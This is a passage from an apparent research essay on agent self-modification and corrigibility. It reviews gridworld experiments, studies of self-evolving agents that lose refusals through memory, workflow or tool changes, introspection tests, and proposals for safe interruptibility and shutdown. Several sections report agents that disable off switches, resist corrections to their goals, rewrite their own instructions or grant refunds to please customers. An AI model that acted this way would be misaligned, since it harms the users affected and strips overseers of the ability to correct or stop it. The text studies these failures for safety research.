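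In Gallego's study, the whisky changes the executed moves but not the process that chose them. The model that reads the results afterwards has the same weights and specification as before the drink, so it can learn from the accident, as Rainbow Sarsa did.

Prior knowledge makes the results harder to interpret. The test has been public since 2017, so a model may have read about it. A model may also guess that W is something to avoid, such as water or a wall. In another of the gridworlds, Çağatan and Zhao found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it had misunderstood the map. It mistook an interruption cell for an object to collect, walked into it and concluded that it had picked the object up. A model could also avoid whisky because of a misunderstanding. Gallego acknowledges that both of his models bring knowledge about gridworlds and safety, but they still drank when their instructions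 stayed fixed.

A further test could train a language model in a gridworld where drinking whisky does make its moves random. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models on other gridworlds with GRPO. In their setup, GRPO plays four episodes from the same starting point and reinforces the behaviour in those that earned more than the others. Because it compares total rewards, the harm from random moves would affect what the model learns. GRPO also reinforces the text the model wrote, which contains the intended move. As an earlier section showed, an agent that records its intentions can learn to treat an alteration as a hazard in the world.

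However, GRPO can only compare routes that the model tries. If all four episodes go through the whisky, the model learns which drunk episodes went better by chance, but nothing about the detour. This could be a serious obstacle. In a grid with a dangerous shortcut, the trained models found the shortcut at once and kept using it. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this behaviour but did not prevent it. Çağatan and Zhao attribute it to the models' initial competence, because a model that already heads for the nearest reward rarely samples anything else.

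### When the agent's own parts change

Rewriting a specification changes the agent's policy, which can be harmful. In another of Gallego's environments, a boat race, the agent should go clockwise round a track. Claude did this from the start. In the run that Gallego reports round by round, the agent that reflected on reward alone then rewrote its instructions twice. Its score on the intended task fell from 20 to −10, and even the reward it could see fell from 10 to −5. Agents that also received warnings kept to the safe route in the median run.

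Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied such changes in agents designed to improve themselves. They define "misevolution" as self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful behaviour. They treat an agent's policy as four parts that can change: the language model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the steps the agent follows to produce an answer). After each task, an update rule revises one or more of these parts based on what happened. The designer chooses the rule to improve task performance.

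The most direct way to change a language model's policy is to change its weights. Shao and colleagues compared models that had trained themselves on coding or planning tasks they had created with their earlier versions on standard safety tests. Safety declined in every model that had trained on data it generated. They also repeated the self-training of two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps. The decline was gradual, and it occurred even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

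An agent that operates a computer changed in a similar way after training on tasks selected to address its own failures. It stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided clicking on phishing websites.

Weights don't have to change for safety to suffer. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software problems three times and summarise the strategies that had helped. They then asked for harmful programs, with those strategies included in the prompt. In a separate experiment, an automatic search spent 20 rounds looking for a better workflow for a coding agent based on Qwen2.5-72B. Both agents became less safe, and adding a safety instruction restored only part of what they had lost:

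| What changed | Result on harmful coding requests | Before | After | With a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced the harmful program | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced the harmful program | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory result has two possible explanations. The agent may have learned to put completing a task above other concerns, or a prompt full of coding advice may make any request look like routine programming. Instructing the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently helped, which is consistent with both explanations.

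The workflow result is easier to explain. The search produced a workflow that generates three answers and combines them, and Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, even if it was harmful. Refusals contain little detail, so the workflow would tend to refuse only when all three answers were refusals. If each answer were a refusal 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time, which is close to the observed 5.6%. This is a rough check, because answers to the same request aren't independent. The workflow result shows how an agent can become much less safe even though its underlying model behaves exactly as before.

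Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to offer refunds to please customers. The team also tested leading models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 40 further cases with handwritten memories. More than 60% of the time, the models chose what had worked before over what the user needed. Without memories, they never did. The handwritten cases show that models are susceptible to misleading memories, but not how often such memories would arise.

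Tools that an agent writes and keeps carry a similar risk. In 25 tests, an agent first wrote a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, it handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. An agent that wrote new code for every task might make many of the same mistakes, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of keeping tools.

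In all these experiments, the agent's policy changed because the change had helped with a task, and no step compared the new policy with the old one by the old policy's standards. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would make that comparison before every change, and Opryshko and colleagues' method makes a limited version of it. A designer could make a similar comparison for a change to an agent's memory or workflow by testing whether the updated agent still refuses the requests it refused before.

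Shao and colleagues tried their repairs after the damage had occurred. For one self-trained model, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below the model's original level.

### Can a model tell that it has been changed?

An agent might guard against such changes if it could notice them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a language model could notice changes to its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text.

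Lindsey found the pattern for a concept, such as capital letters, by recording the activations that a text in capitals produced and subtracting the activations that an ordinary text produced. Adding this difference to the model's activations in a later conversation "injects" the concept. In the prompt, Lindsey explained that a researcher might inject a thought and asked the model whether it noticed one. Some trials had no injection.

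The two most capable models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time when the layer and injection strength were the ones that worked best. Other models did worse. In the clearest cases, the model reported an injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own text.

With a hit rate of 20%, a model's failure to report an injected concept would be very weak evidence that there was no injection, even if the model never raised a false alarm. If a researcher injected a concept in half of all trials, the chance of an injection would fall only from 50% to 44% when the model reported nothing. False alarms would also make the model's positive reports less reliable, especially where tampering is rare. As a hypothetical example, if one conversation in 100 were tampered with and the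 false-alarm rate were 2%, only about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

Two follow-up papers use similar tests. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) separately scores whether the model claims to notice something unusual and whether it names the right concept. A general sense that something is wrong could be enough to make an agent protect itself by stopping and asking for help, but the agent would need to know what had changed to predict how it will behave. The title of *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) suggests that models can notice a change without identifying its content. One of the paper's prompts shows the model a record of an earlier conversation and asks whether it can detect an injection from its current internal state.

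Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the whisky problem, because it separates the output a model intended from the output that appeared. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation. When asked about the word, Claude normally said it was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. The model apparently checks its output against a trace of what it had been about to say.

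A drunk agent with this ability could notice that its moves no longer matched its intentions. The experiment also shows that this check fails when an alteration changes the intention along with the action, because the two still match. Self-training and misleading memories both alter an agent in this way.

Lindsey cautions that models still usually fail to notice, that the setting is unlike anything they meet in ordinary use, and that they add details about their experience that nobody can verify. Lindsey also notes that the mechanism is unknown and may be quite narrow. The best layer for detecting the inserted word differed from the best layer for detecting injected concepts, which suggests that models have several separate abilities to observe themselves rather than a single one.

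Injected concepts are also temporary, while fine-tuning (further training on new examples) changes a model's weights and has lasting effects. Lindsey cites earlier studies in which models could to some extent identify tendencies they had learned and predict their own behaviour. Most of that work did not examine activations, so it leaves open whether a correct self-description comes from the model's internal state, or was learned from its training text or inferred from its earlier answers. In any of these cases, the description could still be useful to a supervisor who wants to know what the training did.

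### Noticing a change and foreseeing one

A model that detects an injected concept has a signal similar to the flag in the original whisky grid, and that flag didn't stop Rainbow DQN from drinking the whisky. The signal also comes too late to prevent the first alteration. Models that describe tendencies they acquired from past fine-tuning have the same limitation.

To avoid a change, an agent needs to predict how it would behave if it installed a particular tool or kept a particular memory. In the closest experiment to such a choice, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools for their own use. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. When instructed to assess the project's safety first, that model refused 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate rose from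 2.7% to 68.5%.

The models could evidently recognise many of the dangers but seldom looked for them without being asked. This is knowledge about software, however, and doesn't require a self-model. A model can judge that a program leaks data without predicting anything about its own later choices. Nor would the same inspection have caught the memory and workflow changes, which contained nothing malicious. (A high refusal rate is also useful only if the agent still accepts harmless projects.)

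Gallego's agents suggest that an agent could also avoid a change by reading a written note about it. Each call to the model starts with no memory apart from the written specification, so the model that plans the second round has never drunk whisky in its current context. It avoids the whisky because of a note left by an earlier call. A different agent that had never encountered the whisky could use the same note. This solves part of the problem of changes that an agent can't survive, provided that something records the first accident and the change can't affect the record.

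To test directly for a predictive self-model, researchers could show an agent three rounds of coding strategies before adding them to its memory, and ask how often it would refuse harmful requests afterwards. The agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused 54.4% of harmful requests after this change. The agent's prediction would have to be more accurate than another model's, given the same information, because otherwise general knowledge about language models could explain it. If it were more accurate, researchers could let the agent decide whether to accept the memory, and see whether it used the prediction.

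## Whether an agent that guards its policy will accept authorised changes

An agent that can foresee and refuse a harmful change to itself may also refuse a change that its operators want. Operators need to stop machines for maintenance or in an emergency, and designers need to correct mistakes found after an agent has started work. To the agent, such an intervention can look like an accident. A drunk agent in the whisky grid makes moves it did not choose, and so does an agent whose operator has taken over its controls. Reward usually falls in both cases, and it does not distinguish damage from supervision.

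*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the problem to persistence. An agent that keeps going after setbacks is useful on long projects, but it may treat a shutdown order as another setback to overcome.

### Learning as if interruptions will stop

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside, which matters more to the owner. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, and it earns nothing. Ignoring the time the robot spends going out, carrying boxes then earns 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, even though the owner still cares more about the boxes outside.

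Part of their remedy is to change how the person intervenes. When someone carries the robot indoors, the robot experiences this as an event in the world. If the person instead takes over the robot's controls and drives it indoors, the robot's records look as if it had decided to go in. Orseau and Armstrong call the behaviour that takes over the interruption policy, π_INT. The executed policy is then

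θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

Here π is the agent's policy and h is its history. I(h) specifies whether the agent should be interrupted, for instance because an operator has sent a signal, and θ limits the probability that the interruption takes effect. The designers build both I and θ into the agent, so only triggers they have chosen, such as a digitally signed message, can interrupt it.

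An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't bias what it eventually learns. As θ, the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect, rises towards 1, the agent's own policy must approach the best policy for a world without interruptions. Such an agent acts as if no one will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prevent interruptions or to seek them.

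A small example from the paper shows how a learner can fail this test. In one room, the agent can stay for 0.9 points or move on for 1 point. In the next room, it earns 1 point again unless an interruption occurs, in which case it earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, moving on is worth 2 without interruptions, and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time, moving on is worth at most

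1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in the first room for good.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Q-learning values the next state by its best action, so its update is the same whichever action the operator forces there. Sarsa uses the forced action in its update, so its value estimates come to reflect the reward lost to interruptions. "Safe Sarsa" fixes this with a small change. It draws the next action in the update from the agent's own policy, which is the rule that Langlois and Everitt later called Virtual Sarsa.

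The guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. It can't do this if an operator always stops it in the same place, so some interruptions must fail. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the share that fail after n visits to a state is c/√n, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent would ignore one signal in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. That is a serious drawback for an emergency stop, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether this share could fall faster. An agent that has finished learning doesn't need the schedule, because interruptions can no longer affect its policy.

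"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves a weaker version of safe interruptibility for a theoretical agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. The paper presents this agent as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The proof shows that great intelligence needn't lead to resistance. But this agent plans as though its own policy will choose all its later actions, so it accepts interruptions only because it doesn't expect them.

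### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues built a gridworld to test for safe interruptibility. The agent must cross a warehouse through a narrow corridor, where operators often need to stop it from running into workers. The interruption cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends, while the agent keeps losing a point per step. A button elsewhere in the grid disables the interruption, but using it makes the route longer.

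The agent earns much more reward on average by pressing the button. If the direct route takes ten steps, the agent scores 40 when it gets through and −100 when it doesn't, for an average of −30. A detour of four extra steps to press the button would guarantee a score of 36. Leike and colleagues therefore judge the agent by a separate score that it never sees, which counts only the episodes without an interruption, where the detour wastes time.

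A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow DQN ignored the interruptions. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code slightly to get this result. An interrupted agent that tries to move left is forced to move up instead, and the change made Rainbow learn from the move up. If it had recorded the move left, it could have learned that moving left often fails in that cell, which would have given it a reason to press the button.

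Rainbow DQN thus did the right thing at the off switch and the wrong thing with the whisky. Langlois and Everitt found the same split when they ran four algorithms on both problems:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm passed both tests. Langlois and Everitt explain that each one either accounts for interventions or doesn't, whatever their purpose. Q-learning leaves the off-switch button alone, but this is no evidence that it respects the operator. It does so for the same reason that it drinks the whisky, because it calculates its values as if it will choose all its later moves itself.

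The Virtual Sarsa result is the least certain of the four. Langlois and Everitt used a fixed learning rate in this environment because, with the usual shrinking rate, the agent was extremely slow to learn the disadvantage of a permanent interruption. Late in training, Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch, and individual runs alternated between the two strategies. They attribute this to instability from the fixed rate.

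### Sorting the interventions in advance

As an earlier section explained, Q-learning learns to avoid an alteration if it records its intended moves and ignores the alteration if it records the executed ones. It can therefore pass both tests if the designer uses one kind of record for the whisky and the other for the off switch:

| Recorded while drunk | Recorded during an interruption | Q-learning drinks? | Q-learning disables the switch? |
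|---|---|---|---|
| Executed moves | Executed moves | Yes | No |
| Intended moves | Intended moves | No | Yes |
| Intended moves | Executed moves | No | No |
| Executed moves | Intended moves | Yes | Yes |

Langlois and Everitt tested only the combination in the first row. The others follow from their argument.

The third row gives the behaviour a designer wants, but only for interventions that the designer has foreseen and the agent's software can tell apart. For any other intervention, the software records either the executed move or the intended move, depending on its default. If it records the executed move, the agent won't learn to avoid a new kind of damage, and if it records the intended move, the agent will learn to avoid a new kind of supervision.

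Sorting changes by type can also fail when authorised changes and damage come through the same mechanism. Random firing by a faulty off switch counts as damage, and so does an intruder's use of the operator's stolen signing key. An agent that records executed moves whenever the switch fires can't learn to avoid either.

Some interventions can't be sorted this way. If a person picks the robot up and carries it, the world changes without any action by the robot, so recording a different action doesn't hide the event. A designer also can't treat an intervention as part of the environment's dynamics if it depends on what the agent would do in other states, as when a supervisor first tests the policy in a simulation.

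### Why a realistic agent resists correction

Safe interruptibility covers only part of what operators need. Yudkowsky (2017) describes it in *Interruptibility* as a subproblem of corrigibility, the problem of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct what they see as their mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct. If it isn't, the designers need to change the agent's goal as well as stop its movements.

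The realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues resist authorised changes, because a correction to their utility function looks harmful when they evaluate it with their current one.

Suppose the designer of the chess agent meant to reward wins but rewarded captured pieces by mistake, and now offers it a corrected utility function. By the old goal, the agent earns 0.6 per move if it carries on and 0.2 if it starts playing to win. By the new goal, playing to win earns 0.5. These numbers are invented, and the discount factor is 0.9 as before. Counting from the first move after the decision, the three value functions give:

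| Value function | Keeping the old goal | Accepting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 5 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 2 |

The realistic agent would sacrifice up to 4 points to keep its mistaken goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the correction, but it would also be indifferent to a patch that ruined its play. Q-learning showed the same strengths and weaknesses in the gridworlds. The hedonistic agent refuses only because the new goal is harder to satisfy. It would accept any goal that earned 0.7, whoever offered it.

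Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent may also stop itself from learning what its designers want. In some value-learning designs, the utility function changes as evidence comes in. A realistic agent judges those changes by its current utility function, so it expects them to make its future behaviour worse and has a reason to switch the learning off. If the utility function instead stays fixed and refers to whatever the designers want, new evidence helps the agent maximise it, so learning remains worthwhile.

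As described earlier, the agent may also remove its own exploration. It could then keep a wrong model of the world indefinitely, and it would lose the protection of Orseau and Armstrong's theorems, which don't cover agents that never explore.

### Overrides that an agent can and can't adapt to

Whether an override leads to resistance also depends on when it happens. The causal models in *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, can represent this because they have two variables for each decision, one for the action and one for the rule that produces it. An override in a single episode can set the action without changing the rule. If the override is present throughout training, the agent learns with it in place, and the rule may change in response.

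They illustrate the distinction with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way 25% of the time. Going right finds the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Suppose the mouse slips 75% of the time. If it slips this often in only one episode, after it has learned its habits, it still tries to go right, and its chance of finding the cheese falls to 30%. If it slips this often in every episode, it learns to head left, and its chance returns to 70%.

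An operator's override can be treated like the ice. A researcher could test whether an algorithm adapts to interruptions by changing how often they occur, retraining the agent and checking whether its policy changes. By this test, Empirical Sarsa adapts to the off switch but Q-learning does not.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. Under this definition, a frozen policy, which no longer learns, is usually not an agent by itself, although the policy and its training process together are. Interrupting a frozen policy can't teach it to avoid the off switch. But it may already avoid the switch because of what it learned in training, and an agent that makes new plans while it runs can adapt without more training.

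### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Compensating the agent is one way to remove its reason to resist. Orseau and Armstrong trace the idea to a 2015 proposal by Armstrong. In the chess example, the designer would give the realistic agent 4 points for accepting the correction, which would make both options worth 6. Yudkowsky describes a version in which a learning agent updates after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

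The main objection is that an indifferent agent has no reason to maintain its off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set for corrigible agents in 2015, including a tendency to repair broken safety measures. An agent that expects the same total reward whether or not the switch works gains nothing by repairing it. Designers could reward repairs, but they would then have to make sure the reward didn't give the agent a reason to break the switch first. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), building an agent that stays indifferent to correction remains an unsolved problem.

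### Making the agent unsure of its goal

*The Veto Variable* argues that an agent with any settled goal has a reason to resist human overrides if it regards them as outside interference with no corrective value. This reason can disappear if the agent is unsure of its goal. In the off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, the agent treats the human's decision to switch it off as evidence about what it should do.

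For example, suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets a human decide, and the human stops the plan only when it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent therefore gains 4 points on average by keeping the off switch working.

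This approach can give the agent reason to avoid the whisky but keep the off switch, without a designer having to classify them beforehand. An operator tends to stop the agent when its plan is bad, so the agent can learn something useful from an interruption. The whisky randomises good and bad moves alike, so the agent learns nothing about its goal from it. But the agent needs a model of the operator, which a Q-learning agent lacks.

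The argument weakens if the human makes mistakes or the agent is overconfident, as *The Veto Variable* notes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, and the agent believes its plan is good with probability p, letting the human decide is worth 10p − 10e. Going ahead is worth 20p − 10. An agent that leans towards its plan should therefore defer only if

e < 1 − p

The agent tolerates a human error rate of up to 40% at p = 0.6 but only 1% at p = 0.99, so it becomes less willing to defer as it grows more certain. If its confidence is justified, it would arguably be right to go ahead, because the human would be wrong more often than the agent. But this does little to reassure an operator who can't check whether the confidence is justified, and overconfident agents with faulty goals most need an off switch.

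### Removing preferences about when shutdown happens

Elliott Thornley has proposed an agent that doesn't need to be unsure of its goal. *The Veto Variable* describes the agent as having incomplete preferences and being neutral between trajectories of different lengths. It can prefer one 100-step future to another, but it has no preference between a 50-step future and a 100-step one. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown.

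Such an agent should still avoid the whisky, because drinking it worsens performance over any given number of steps. A fatal accident is harder to handle. If hitting a rock stops a Mars rover completely, the crash shortens its future just as an operator's shutdown does, so a rover that is neutral about how long it runs seems to have no reason to avoid the rock. One reply is that many accidents leave a machine running but unable to do its work, and the agent would have reason to avoid those. This helps only if the designer's definition of shutdown excludes a wrecked machine.

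### Rewarding the agent for accepting a signal

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses a gridworld to test goals that lead an agent to accept updates. Two tiles can shut the agent down, but only one is meant to, and each tile has a button that disables it. On the designated tile, each move also has a version that rejects the shutdown signal. In one phase of training, the agent uses only these versions there, so it can learn the value of its routes when nothing stops it. A small reward for accepting shutdown can then make accepting slightly better than rejecting.

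The designated tile sent a signal 90% of the time. The agent accepted shutdown in 89.06% of runs in one case and 92.19% in another, which would match 57 and 59 runs out of 64, so both results are consistent with an agent that accepted every signal it received.

If the reward is large and no signal comes, the agent does best by stepping back onto the tile until one does, so it seeks shutdown instead of merely accepting it. A smaller reward reduces this incentive. The designer still has to specify which tile is authorised, as with sorting the interventions above.

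*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a more general obstacle to solving the problem with rewards. It concludes that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the corrigibility criteria it takes from Soares and colleagues in every environment of a certain type. In these environments, one action switches the agent off, after which it receives no reward, and another rewires its reward to more than twice the normal maximum. Some catastrophic states also give a positive reward.

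With a discount factor of 0.9 and a normal maximum of 1 point per step, carrying on is worth at most 10, while rewiring is worth more than 18 from the next step onwards. A realistic agent would refuse to rewire itself, but switching off would still be worth nothing by its present goal. The gridworld result doesn't contradict this proof, since the agent there couldn't rewire its reward. The proof suggests keeping the value of accepting correction separate from the task reward and ranking it higher. With a strict ranking, however, the agent might neglect its task whenever the task carried even a slight risk to the off switch, so the designer would also have to decide which risks are small enough to ignore.

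### When an agent should ask for shutdown

Most of these proposals aim for an agent that neither prevents shutdown nor causes it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* would let an agent cause shutdown requests but still forbid it from preventing them in circumstances that have to be specified. It argues that an agent may be right to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to a catastrophe.

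Letting an agent request shutdown would also help when it is damaged. A robot that notices its moves no longer match the ones it intended could call its operator instead of carrying on, which a strict ban on causing shutdown would forbid. But an agent could learn to ask for shutdown whenever its task became unrewarding. A designer could allow requests only in certain circumstances, such as when the robot detects a mismatch between intended and executed moves, but this would work only if the damaged robot's fault detector still worked.
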